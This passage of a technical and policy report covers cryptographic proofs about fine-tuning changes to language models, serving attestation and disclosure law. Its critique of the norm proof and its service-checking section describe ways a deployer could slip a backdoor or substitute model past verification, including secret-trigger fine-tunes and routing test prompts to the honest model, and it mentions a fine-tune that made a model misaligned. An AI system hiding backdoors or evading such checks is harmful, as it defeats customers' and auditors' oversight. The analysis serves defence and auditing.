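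A Merkle tree lets the developer open part of a commitment. The developer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value is left. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 2²⁴ entries, so proving the value of one entry takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

Other commitments support arithmetic. In the following toy version, every result is a remainder after division by 23. To commit to a weight m, stored as a whole number, the developer picks a secret random number r and publishes 2^m × 3^r. Suppose that a weight is 5 both before and after fine-tuning, and that the random numbers are 4 and 7:

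```
before:   2^5 × 3^4   →  16
after:    2^5 × 3^7   →  18
```

The two published values differ, so an outsider can't tell whether the weight changed. If it didn't, dividing the second value by the first cancels 2^5 and leaves a power of 3. Here the quotient is 4, because 16 × 4 = 64, which leaves 18. The developer can therefore prove that the weight is unchanged by proving that they know which power of 3 gives 4. The answer is the third power, and a zero-knowledge proof keeps even that secret:

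1. The developer picks another random number, 6, and sends 3^6, which leaves 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, such as 5.
3. The developer sends 6 + 5 × 3 = 21, which reduces to 10 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The verifier checks that 3^10 equals 16 × 4^5. Both leave 8.

The response of 10 reveals nothing, because the verifier doesn't know the 6 that went into it. A developer who didn't know the power could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. Large numbers also prevent a form of cheating that works in the toy version, where anyone can find a power of 3 that equals 2 and use it to disguise a changed weight.

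Developers can also compute the challenge by hashing all the earlier messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### Fine-Tuning Integrity

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, apply these tools to residuals. In their scheme, a provider publishes a commitment to the base model. A deployer fine-tunes that model, publishes a commitment to the result, and proves that the residual obeys an agreed policy. A verifier, such as a customer or an auditor, checks the proof against both commitments without seeing any weights. The policy can set a different limit for each matrix, either on the rank or norm of its residual or on how many of its entries may change.

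In the paper's main example, a company hires a cloud service to fine-tune a model and allows only LoRA updates of rank 4 or less. The service secretly adds a backdoor that needs a rank-20 change. It then can't produce a valid proof for the weights it has committed to.

The scheme assumes that the commitment to the base is correct. This is a weak point when one company is both provider and deployer, because it could commit to a base that already contains a backdoor. To prevent this, the verifier needs a base commitment that an outsider has tied to a particular model, ideally one the outsider has already examined.

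### The low-rank proof

The proof that the change has low rank turns matrices into polynomials. The 2 × 2 example from the start of the report is enough to show each step, with its weights written in tenths so that they are whole numbers.

1. Write each matrix as a polynomial in X and Y. The row of an entry sets the power of X and the column sets the power of Y, both counted from zero. W0 becomes 20 − 10Y + 10X + 30XY, and W1 becomes 21 − 10Y + 12X + 30XY. Their difference is 1 + 2X.
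2. Publish commitments to both polynomials.
3. Split the residual into r column-times-row products. Each product becomes a polynomial in X alone times a polynomial in Y alone. The example has rank 1, so one pair is enough: f(X) = 1 + 2X and g(Y) = 1. The deployer commits to these as well.
4. Only now does the verifier choose a random point, such as X = 3 and Y = 5.
5. The deployer gives the value of each polynomial at that point, with proofs that the values match the commitments: 457 for W1, 450 for W0, 7 for f and 1 for g.
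6. The verifier checks that 457 − 450 = 7 × 1.

Suppose instead that the 0.2 is one place to the right, so that the residual has rank 2 and its polynomial is 1 + 2XY. A deployer who still claims rank 1 has to commit to f and g before learning which point the verifier picked. With f(X) = 1 + 2X and g(Y) = Y, the product at (3, 5) is 35, but the residual's polynomial equals 31, so the verifier rejects the claim. These polynomials would pass only if the verifier picked Y = 1.

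By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/q, where q is the number of values each coordinate can take. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, D is 8,190. Shang and Chen use a q of at least 2²⁵⁶, so a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

The example shows the values, but a fully zero-knowledge version has to hide them too. Otherwise someone who had guessed the whole residual could use the values to confirm the guess.

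The proof tests for exact rank, so an honest developer can fail it. If the developer merges a LoRA adapter into the base and rounds the result to bf16, the rounding errors will usually give the stored difference a much higher rank. The developer can avoid this by committing to the exact sum of the base and the adapter, but then the rounded weights on the server differ slightly from the committed ones.

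### Sparse changes, and changes without structure

To prove that at most k weights changed, the deployer commits to the changes and to a list of zeros and ones that marks the changed positions. The deployer then proves separately that the list contains at most k ones and that every unmarked position has a change of zero. The verifier then draws a random multiplier for every weight and checks that the marked changes account for the whole difference between the two models.

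Suppose the real changes are (3, 0, 0, 5) and the deployer, who is allowed only one change, declares (3, 0, 0, 0). With the multipliers 7, 2, 9 and 4, the real changes add up to 41 and the declared ones to 21. The two sums would match only if the last multiplier were zero. The positions of the changes stay hidden, which matters because in very lightly trained models they can leak a lot of information.

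These proofs are short only when k, the number of permitted changes, is small. In Shang and Chen's tests, the proofs took 15 KB for k = 100 and 30 KB for k = 200, or 150 bytes per permitted change. At that rate, a proof that at most 10% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model changed would take 120 GB, several times the size of the model. Updates from reinforcement learning are often sparse, largely because of rounding, but they seldom change as few as several hundred weights.

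For changes without useful structure, the paper concludes that if a policy lets some fixed share of a model's n weights change in any way, a proof of compliance must grow at least in proportion to n. In the argument, Alice has the base model, Bob has the fine-tuned one, and they want to know whether the two differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. Alice sends Bob a proof and he runs the verifier. A short proof would let them solve the problem with a short message, but the paper cites a result that the message has to be long.

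The published sketch doesn't establish this. Alice has to run the prover, which by the paper's definition needs both models, and she has only one. Her problem is also easier than the sketch assumes. Suppose 10% of the weights may change and a cheat changes 30%. Alice can send the weights at 100 random positions. Bob will find about 10 mismatches in the honest case and about 30 in the cheating case, and a cut-off of 20 gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time for a model of any size. The known linear bound is for pairs of distances that are much closer together. An argument based on such close pairs might still work, because a sound proof system has to reject even one change over the limit.

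A corrected bound would apply only to proofs that hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Against opponents with realistic computing power, general-purpose proof systems already give short proofs of almost any property. In Shang and Chen's comparison, one such system, Groth16, proves a norm limit in 192 bytes but takes about 11 hours to produce the proof for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix. Structure is therefore useful mainly because it can reduce the prover's work.

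### A flaw in the norm proof

The norm proof uses random signs. The verifier attaches a random plus or minus to every entry of Δ and looks at the total, z. For a residual with entries 0.1 and 0.2, z is either ±0.3 or ±0.1. The average of z² over all the possible signs is 0.05, which is exactly the squared Frobenius norm, so totals like these do contain information about the size of a change. The deployer computes m of them and proves in zero knowledge that none exceeds a threshold τ. For a norm limit ε and a permitted error rate δ, the paper sets:

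```
m = 4 · ln(1/δ) / ε²  (rounded up)        τ = ε · √(2 · ln(2m/δ))
```

The threshold is high enough that an honest change almost always passes. Shang and Chen also claim that an oversized change almost always fails, but their proof, in the appendix, contains an error. It starts from an inequality that limits the probability of a total far above the norm, then uses the same expression to limit the probability of a total below the threshold. The inequality doesn't provide that second limit, which the proof needs to show that an oversized change is likely to produce a total large enough to fail.

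The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, but the paper doesn't report them. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, there are 19 totals and the threshold is about 4.06. According to the theorem, a change that passes should have a norm of at most about 1.34, except with a probability of roughly 1%. But if a deployer changes a single entry by 4.0, every total is either 4.0 or −4.0, whatever the signs are, so the change always passes even though its norm is four times the limit ε.

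Changes spread evenly over a matrix also tend to pass. The paper's attack test used m = 40 and δ = 0.005, which gives a threshold of about 4.40ε. If an evenly spread change has a norm of 1.5ε, each total approximately follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5ε and exceeds the threshold 0.34% of the time. At least one of the 40 totals then exceeds it in about 13% of trials, so the verifier should have rejected around 63 of the 500 attacks. Shang and Chen report 498 rejections, or 99.6%. Their prototype may apply a different rule from the one in the paper.

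One such rule would limit the average of the squared totals. With 40 totals and a limit of 1.2ε², it would reject about 99% of the evenly spread attacks and pass nearly all changes with a norm of 0.8ε, the paper's example of a compliant change. It would also catch the single-entry attack every time, because every squared total would be 16ε². It would wrongly reject about 18% of changes with a norm of exactly ε, the largest allowed, but using more totals would reduce that share.

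The protocol lists the random signs among its public parameters, but the verifier should draw them only after the deployer has committed to the weights. A deployer who knew all 40 sets of signs in advance could construct an enormous change that made every total zero.

An error rate of 0.5% is also too high for a proof that the deployer generates alone. The deployer can privately recommit to the same weights with new random numbers, which give new signs, until the proof passes. At the paper's 19 seconds per attempt for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, 200 attempts would take about an hour.

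Finally, the paper defines its norm policy with the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, but the random totals measure the Frobenius norm. A 4096 × 4096 change whose singular values all equal ε satisfies the policy, but its Frobenius norm is 64ε, so the test would almost certainly reject it. Until Shang and Chen correct these problems, a verifier shouldn't rely on the norm proof. These problems don't affect the low-rank or sparse proofs.

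### The GPT-2 test

Shang and Chen tried all three proofs on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text with rank-8 LoRA. The policy applied a different limit to each part of the network:

| Part of the network | Limit | Matrices | Proof size | Verification | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rank 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 min |
| Feedforward | Norm 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 min |
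| Token embedding | 200 changed entries | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 s |
| Total | | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 min |

All 48 attention matrices passed when the rank limit was 8 and failed when it was 4. In separate attack tests, the verifier rejected all 500 rank-16 changes when the rank limit was 8, and all 500 changes that altered 500 entries when the limit was 100 entries.

The paper compares the 1.7 MB proof with 216 MB for the raw differences, a 127-fold reduction. But a LoRA update can be sent as adapters, which at rank 8 would take about 2.4 MB for the 48 attention matrices with 32-bit numbers. The proofs for these adapters are still about 22 times smaller than that, but the main benefit of a proof is that it keeps the change secret, while sending the adapters would reveal it.

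The norm proofs have the flaw, and they make up most of the total. With a limit of 3.0 and the settings from the attack test, a deployer could change one feedforward weight by 13 and always pass.

The timings also call for caution because the prototype, a Python program, only simulates its polynomial commitments. The test measures how running time grows with matrix size, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a secure version would take. Real commitments of the planned kind require elliptic-curve operations, as does Groth16, whose proofs take 3.2 ms to check in the paper's comparison. If each of the 48 attention proofs took that long, checking them all would take about 0.15 seconds instead of 0.001, which is still fast. Proving time could rise much more, because a real commitment to a 4096 × 4096 matrix involves work on each of its 16.8 million entries.

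Two results in the test are also hard to explain. The changes to matrices without adapters had norms of 0.3 to 2.9, although ordinary LoRA leaves those matrices frozen. Proving took 12.4 seconds for both GPT-2's token embedding and a 2048 × 2048 matrix in another test, although the embedding has about nine times as many entries and proving time otherwise grew in proportion to size.

### Proving how the developer trained the model

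Another kind of proof shows that a declared training procedure produced the fine-tuned weights from a particular base model. It does not establish a limit on the size or rank of the change.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes the broader of two such systems. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the base model, a commitment to the dataset, and the hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the adapter ranks, the optimiser and its settings, the learning-rate schedule, the rule for choosing examples, and quotas such as at most 5% medical examples in each pass through the data. For every training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the new adapter weights follow from the old ones under the declared rules. Thousands of these step proofs are then merged into a single 4.1 MB proof that takes about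 0.18 seconds to verify.

The developer can choose examples with a public random seed, which lets anyone repeat the selection, or keep the choices hidden and prove that they were valid. Hiding the choices added 6.4% to the proving time. When the researchers secretly altered the learning rate or an optimiser setting during training, the proof failed.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so training must use fixed-point arithmetic and table-based approximations of functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These changes raised the model's perplexity by 2.2–3.0% compared with ordinary LoRA training.

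The dataset commitment makes claims about the data harder to change later, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. The developer labels each example's source, licence and subject, and the proof relies on these labels being correct. A developer who labelled patient records as general text could prove that they had stayed within the medical quota even if they had exceeded it.

A hospital that wants to know whether a developer used its records needs more than the commitment itself. The developer can easily use the Merkle tree behind the commitment to prove that a record is in the dataset. To prove that a record is absent, the developer would have to keep the hashes in sorted order and show that the hashes that would come just before and after the missing one are next to each other. Even this would only rule out an exact copy, because removing one comma from the record would change its hash.

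*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, focuses on proving that the arithmetic of each training step is correct, from calculating the model's answer and the gradients to updating the adapter. For matrix multiplication, it uses the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a check at one random point, much as the low-rank proof does. For functions such as softmax, the developer proves that every input–output pair appears in a public table of correct values. One table for all possible inputs would be too large, so the system splits each softmax input into five parts and uses a table of 65,536 entries for each part.

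The proof hides the base weights as well as the adapter and the training examples, so a developer with a closed base could use it. The researchers tested six models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters on a single A100 graphics card:

| | Shang and Chen | Akgül and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Rank, norm or number of changed weights | Base, dataset, choice of examples, optimiser, quotas | Arithmetic of each LoRA training step |
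| Proving time | 6.2 min for the whole change | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 122–249 s per one-example step, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Verification time | 10.5 ms | About 0.18 s for the whole run | 1.9–3.7 s per step |
| Size | 1.7 MB | 4.1 MB | 136–233 MB of commitments per step |
| Largest model | 124 million parameters | Not stated | 13 billion parameters |

At Liao and colleagues' rates, proving a training run of 10,000 one-example steps would take about 32 days for the 3-billion-parameter model and 93 days for the slowest 13-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the verifier would need about five hours and would receive more than a terabyte of commitments. With Akgül and colleagues' system, proving 10,000 steps at rank 8 one after another would take 47 hours, though several machines could share the work.

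The difference in speed between the two systems is suspiciously large. Akgül and colleagues give a standard batch size of 64 examples, so 16.8 seconds per step comes to about 0.26 seconds per example. That is more than 450 times faster than the best result for VeriLoRA, before counting VeriLoRA's commitments, and Akgül and colleagues' system used at most four graphics cards. A much smaller model could explain some of this, but they never name their base model or give its size. Liao and colleagues' figures are a better starting point for estimating the proving time for a large model.

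### A valid proof and a harmful model

A proof about a residual's structure doesn't limit what the model does. Shang and Chen acknowledge this and recommend using their scheme alongside behavioural testing. Goel and colleagues made thousands of rank-1 residuals that each held a behaviour with a secret trigger, and all of them would satisfy a rank-8 policy. Shang and Chen argue that backdoors typically need changes that are larger, denser or higher in rank than those from normal fine-tuning, but that may hold only for careless attackers.

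In theory, a norm limit of ε also limits how far a model's outputs can move. If L is the most that an output can change per unit of change in the weights, the outputs can move by at most L × ε. For a deep network, the L that one can prove is usually enormous. The limit on the outputs would have to be very tight to be informative, since a shift of 7 in one logit was enough to make "cake" as likely as "car" in the earlier baking example.

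A limit of zero on the weight change is the exception. If a developer proves that no weight has changed since a hospital approved a model, the hospital's earlier tests still apply, provided that the system prompt and surrounding software are also the same. A proof that only certain layers are unchanged is weaker, but it still tells an auditor that any new behaviour from fine-tuning must come from the other layers.

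Developers can also prove directly how the committed model answered a public test. Liao and colleagues cite a system called zkGPT that proves one pass through a version of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. A multiple-choice question may need only one pass, so proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take up to seven hours. The proof would tie a published score to the committed weights, which would stop a developer from testing one model and committing to another. It would not cover the model's behaviour on prompts outside the test.

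### Checking which model the service runs

All these proofs are about committed weights. A developer could commit to a well-behaved model, prove everything a customer asks for, and then answer the customer's queries with a different model, such as a cheaper one, a version rounded to 4 bits, or a later fine-tune.

Proving every answer would solve this, but it is far too slow for a commercial service. Even for GPT-2, proving one pass takes 25 seconds, and a long answer takes hundreds of passes. The practical options are statistical tests and hardware attestation.

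A statistical test compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence with "cake" 40% of the time and a substitute does so 30% of the time. The tester needs about 350 completions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute says "cake" 38% of the time, the tester needs about 9,300 from each. Testers can do better by combining many prompts, or by comparing token probabilities if the service returns them.

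Testers can make the trusted copy themselves if the model's weights are public. When the weights are private, customers have nothing to compare the service with, but an auditor with confidential access to the committed model could run the comparison for them or publish a sample of the model's answers. Customers can also save answers on the day they approve a model and repeat the prompts later. That would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it originally matched the commitment.

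A significant difference doesn't prove deceit, because different hardware, a new system prompt or changed sampling settings can alter the answers of the same weights. A match is also weak evidence against deliberate cheating. A provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the committed model, or serve a fine-tune that behaves differently from that model only when a secret trigger is present. Mixing test prompts with ordinary traffic helps against the first tactic but not the second.

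Related tests are meant to establish a model's ancestry. A 2025 method by Nikolić, Baluta and colleagues uses a model's answers to link it to a source model or family. Akgül and colleagues consider such evidence weaker than a cryptographic proof, because it can make a claimed origin plausible without proving it.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a chip that keeps a program's memory private and can sign a statement about which program is running. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the training front end and the program that chooses examples can optionally run inside an Intel or ARM enclave, which signs a hash of the code and the settings from the manifest. Using the enclave added 3–6% to the running time. The signed statement covers the training software, so a customer can't use it to verify anything about the model that later answers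 queries.

The same technique could cover the service in four steps:

1. The enclave loads the weights and checks them against the published commitment.
2. It creates an encryption key whose secret half never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of the serving program, the commitment and the public half of the key.
4. The customer checks the signature and encrypts each query with that key, so that only the attested program can read it and reply.

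The fourth step stops the developer from showing customers a valid statement from one machine while another machine answers them. The serving program can also round the committed weights to a smaller format after checking them. This resolves the mismatch between exact and rounded weights, as long as the customer knows the program does it.

With attestation, the customer instead has to trust the chip maker's signing keys, assume that nothing leaks through timing or power use, and rely on someone's review of the serving program, since a signed hash is no help if nobody has read the code. Large models also run mostly on graphics cards, so the protection has to cover those as well as the processor.

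## What laws and procurement rules require

The laws in force in late 2026 mainly require documents, so developers who publish cryptographic proofs or serve a model from an enclave do so voluntarily. None of the rules in the table requires developers to publish weights or a residual, but one lets a regulator demand private access to the weights.

| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | About what | Weights? |
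|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training, testing and evaluation results | No |
| EU AI Act, downstream documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their products | Capabilities, limitations, technical specifications | No |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | Main sources of training data | No |
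| EU AI Act, evaluation | Provider of a general-purpose model | The European Commission and its experts | The model itself | Yes, in confidence |
| California AB 2013 | Developer of a generative AI system, or anyone who substantially modifies one | The public | Training datasets | No |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | No |
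| US federal procurement | Vendor of a language model | The agency buying it | Use policy, model card, user guidance | Agencies should avoid asking |

### The EU's one-third line

The European Union's AI Act places most duties concerning a model on its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a working test that counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

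A provider that fine-tunes its own model must keep the documentation up to date. The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission considers this to happen only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

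If training the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A fine-tune that used 10²² operations, 0.3% of the base model's total, would need 100 times as many to reach it.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so to reach a third of the base model's training compute, a modifier has to train on about a third as much text as the base developer did. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. A LoRA fine-tune would need more text because it uses less compute per token. Ordinary training involves three calculations for each layer, which take about equal amounts of compute: its output, the error to pass back to earlier layers, and the gradient of its own weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the gradient calculation, so the modifier would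 need about half as much text as the base developer, or 7.5 trillion tokens.

If a modifier can't be expected to know the base's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base with systemic risk (a legal category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for any other. The base in the example is below the systemic-risk category, so its fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10²², a thirtieth of the usual one. A fine-tune of 5 × 10²² operations would make its developer a provider if the base's compute were unknown, but not if the base developer had published the figure.

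The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also treat compute as an indication, which allows exceptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, presenting the one-third compute threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

### What a modifier over the line must disclose

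The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of providers' main duties, which are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. *Recital 109*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, limits the duties of anyone who modifies a model to the modification. They can add information about the changes and any new data sources to the existing documentation, without documenting the base model again.

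Article 53 thus comes close to requiring a description of what fine-tuning changed, but it mostly covers how the developer made the change. The technical documentation must include evaluation results, but the article doesn't require a comparison of the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The documents for other companies include the architecture, number of parameters, licence, and type and origin of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Annex 12*.

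The template for the public summary from the European Commission (2025) has a field called "Model dependencies", where a developer who fine-tuned a model already on the EU market has to specify that model. The rest of the summary is less precise because *Recital 107* calls for broad coverage instead of technical detail, partly to protect trade secrets. A developer can therefore list the main datasets and describe the other sources in general terms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, a provider who keeps training a model has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

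If the base model is classed as posing systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Stanford's Alpaca diff would not have qualified, because its licence ruled out commercial use. A developer who published an exact residual of an openly licensed base under an equally open licence would have a good argument for the exemption, since anyone could reconstruct the weights. A lossy residual would probably not qualify.

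The exemption rests partly on the view that open weights already provide a high level of transparency. Outsiders can run and test an open-weight model, but finding an unexpected behaviour can take a lot of work. A customer might learn more from two pages of honest documentation than from the weights. Exempt developers must still publish the training summary because, according to the European Commission, open weights don't necessarily reveal much about the data.

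### When the regulator can ask for weights

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists what it can request, including model weights, source code, and access to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. An evaluator with this access to both the fine-tuned model and its base could use almost any of the methods for comparing their weights, activations or outputs.

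The regulation also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't see the test prompts. Outside experts must protect confidential information. The Commission must consider any contracts those experts had with model providers in the previous 12 months.

Getting the base model's weights may be harder. A company that fine-tuned a closed model through its owner's service may hold neither W0 nor W1. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine whether the customer or the owner made the modification, so the owner might have to provide access.

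The documentation duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives these dates. The EU's recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk uses.

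### Fine-tunes below the line

A company has no Article 53 duties for a fine-tune that stays below the one-third threshold. Its customers therefore can't use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the company failed to document the change, but they can complain about the base model's provider.

Contracts can fill some of this gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the base model's provider about their changes. It recommends that providers use licences that require timely reports of fine-tuning and adequate documentation, and that give providers a right to audit. The provider would receive this information but may have little reason to publish it.

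Whoever modifies a model can also acquire duties because of the product's purpose. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk AI system, however little compute it used. The rules for such systems will apply from December 2, 2027. Because these rules depend on how the system is used, the company could have the same duties if it had changed only the system prompt.

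### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold. Since January 1, 2026, it has covered generative AI systems offered to the public in the state, paid or free, with a few exceptions such as systems for national defence. It also covers any substantial modification, which it defines as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning.

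Before releasing such a system or update, the developer has to post information online about its training data. This information includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Under AB 2013, a change in a model's behaviour can trigger a duty to disclose, but the duty covers only the training data. If a company released the fine-tune that made GPT-4o misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiment, it would probably count as a substantial modification. The public notice would describe the roughly 6,000 coding examples used for training, but not the misaligned answers the model gave afterwards.

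AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

SB 53, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

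None of these items is a comparison with the previous version. The statute also doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a change is big enough to report, so two companies could make the same change and only one have to report it. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

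### US federal procurement

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

A vendor can meet the second requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The order directs the Office of Management and Budget, which writes the detailed rules, to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose weights.

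The office issued those rules in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. For an ordinary purchase, an agency obtains an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; user guidance; and a way for users to report problems. The agency can ask for more information when it needs to, such as details of the training that followed pretraining.

This approach works well for biases that the vendor added deliberately and describes honestly, but less well for side effects the vendor hasn't noticed. Kempf and colleagues found that even comparing answers from before and after fine-tuning can miss a bias. An agency worried about a particular bias should write its own test and run it on each new version, which requires only the ability to send prompts.

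### Model cards, licences and the Cursor case

Most fine-tunes fall outside the EU's documentation duties and SB 53, so what outsiders learn about them often depends on custom and licence terms. On Hugging Face, developers can name the base model in a model card field called *base_model*, and a related field records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a lower-precision copy. The *base_model* field normally names a repository but not the exact revision. For the OLMo model that Altaf examined, someone who followed such an entry to the main release would have subtracted the wrong base weights.

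Some licences require developers to name the base model. Since version 3.1, Meta's Llama licence has required anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to begin its name with "Llama", and products that use the model must display "Built with Llama". Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, requires products based on its Kimi K2.5 model to display that name prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

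Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model in its announcement. Within about a day, a user noticed that the model's internal identifier referred to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed that the company had started from an open base model, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the omission doesn't show that Cursor broke the licence.

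Robinson also wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. By that count, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the EU's threshold of one-third. If the Commission counted compute this way and regarded Composer 2 as general-purpose, Cursor would have had to name Kimi in a public summary when it offered the model in the EU. A model that could only write code might not count as general-purpose.

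In this case, the base model became known because Cursor carelessly left an identifier in place. If Cursor had renamed the model internally, its customers might have gone much longer without knowing. They would have had little chance to apply published safety tests of Kimi K2.5 to the product, or to ask whether Cursor's training had changed the results.

### Whether compute tracks a change in behaviour

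The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it mainly because it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can usually do so before training begins, so they know in advance which duties will apply. Compute is also a reasonable guide to how much data a modification used, which matters for copyright and the training summary.

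Training compute is a very poor guide to a change in behaviour. GPT-4o's size is secret, but a similar fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model gives a sense of the scale. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens, the total is 6 × 70 billion × 3 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold of 10²⁴ in the earlier example is almost 800,000 times higher. Lowering it would not help, because a threshold low enough to catch this fine-tune would also catch an enormous number of hobby projects.

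Capabilities can also change quickly with little compute. In Lin and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 7B gained 41 points on GSM8K from the training stage that followed general pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, used about 4 trillion tokens for general pretraining and 150 billion for the later stage, less than 4% as many. If another company had carried out the later stage, its compute would have been far below the one-third threshold, although the improvement in mathematics would surely count as a significant change in capabilities. The Commission's numerical test can therefore miss changes that meet the standard it is meant to implement.

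The opposite error is also possible, because a company could train a model for a long time on more of the same kind of text and hardly change its behaviour. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, using 140 times as many examples made the average weight change only 4.4 times as large. Weight changes are an unreliable guide to behaviour, but this result is another reason to doubt that the effects of fine-tuning grow in proportion to compute.

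Regulators could instead require a short test of the model before and after fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues used 1,523 safety prompts to compare fine-tunes with their bases. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a 70-billion-parameter base and its fine-tune each wrote a 500-token answer to every prompt, they would use about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. That is a sixth of the compute for even the small fine-tune above, though scoring the answers would take more.

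Developers can train on a fixed test's prompts, and the test would miss behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger. It would still be more likely than a compute threshold to catch the kind of fine-tune Betley and colleagues describe. Compute could remain the criterion for the heavier duties, such as notifying the Commission, while a behavioural test determined whether a smaller fine-tune needed a public notice.

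### The case for requiring more, and its limits

Users of a fine-tuned model often can't tell which parts of the base developer's safety testing still apply. The European Commission accepts that the base model's provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk. The provider may not be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications either, and these can also weaken refusals or add backdoors. If a researcher later finds a flaw in a popular base model, customers using a fine-tuned model with an undisclosed base won't know that they may be affected.

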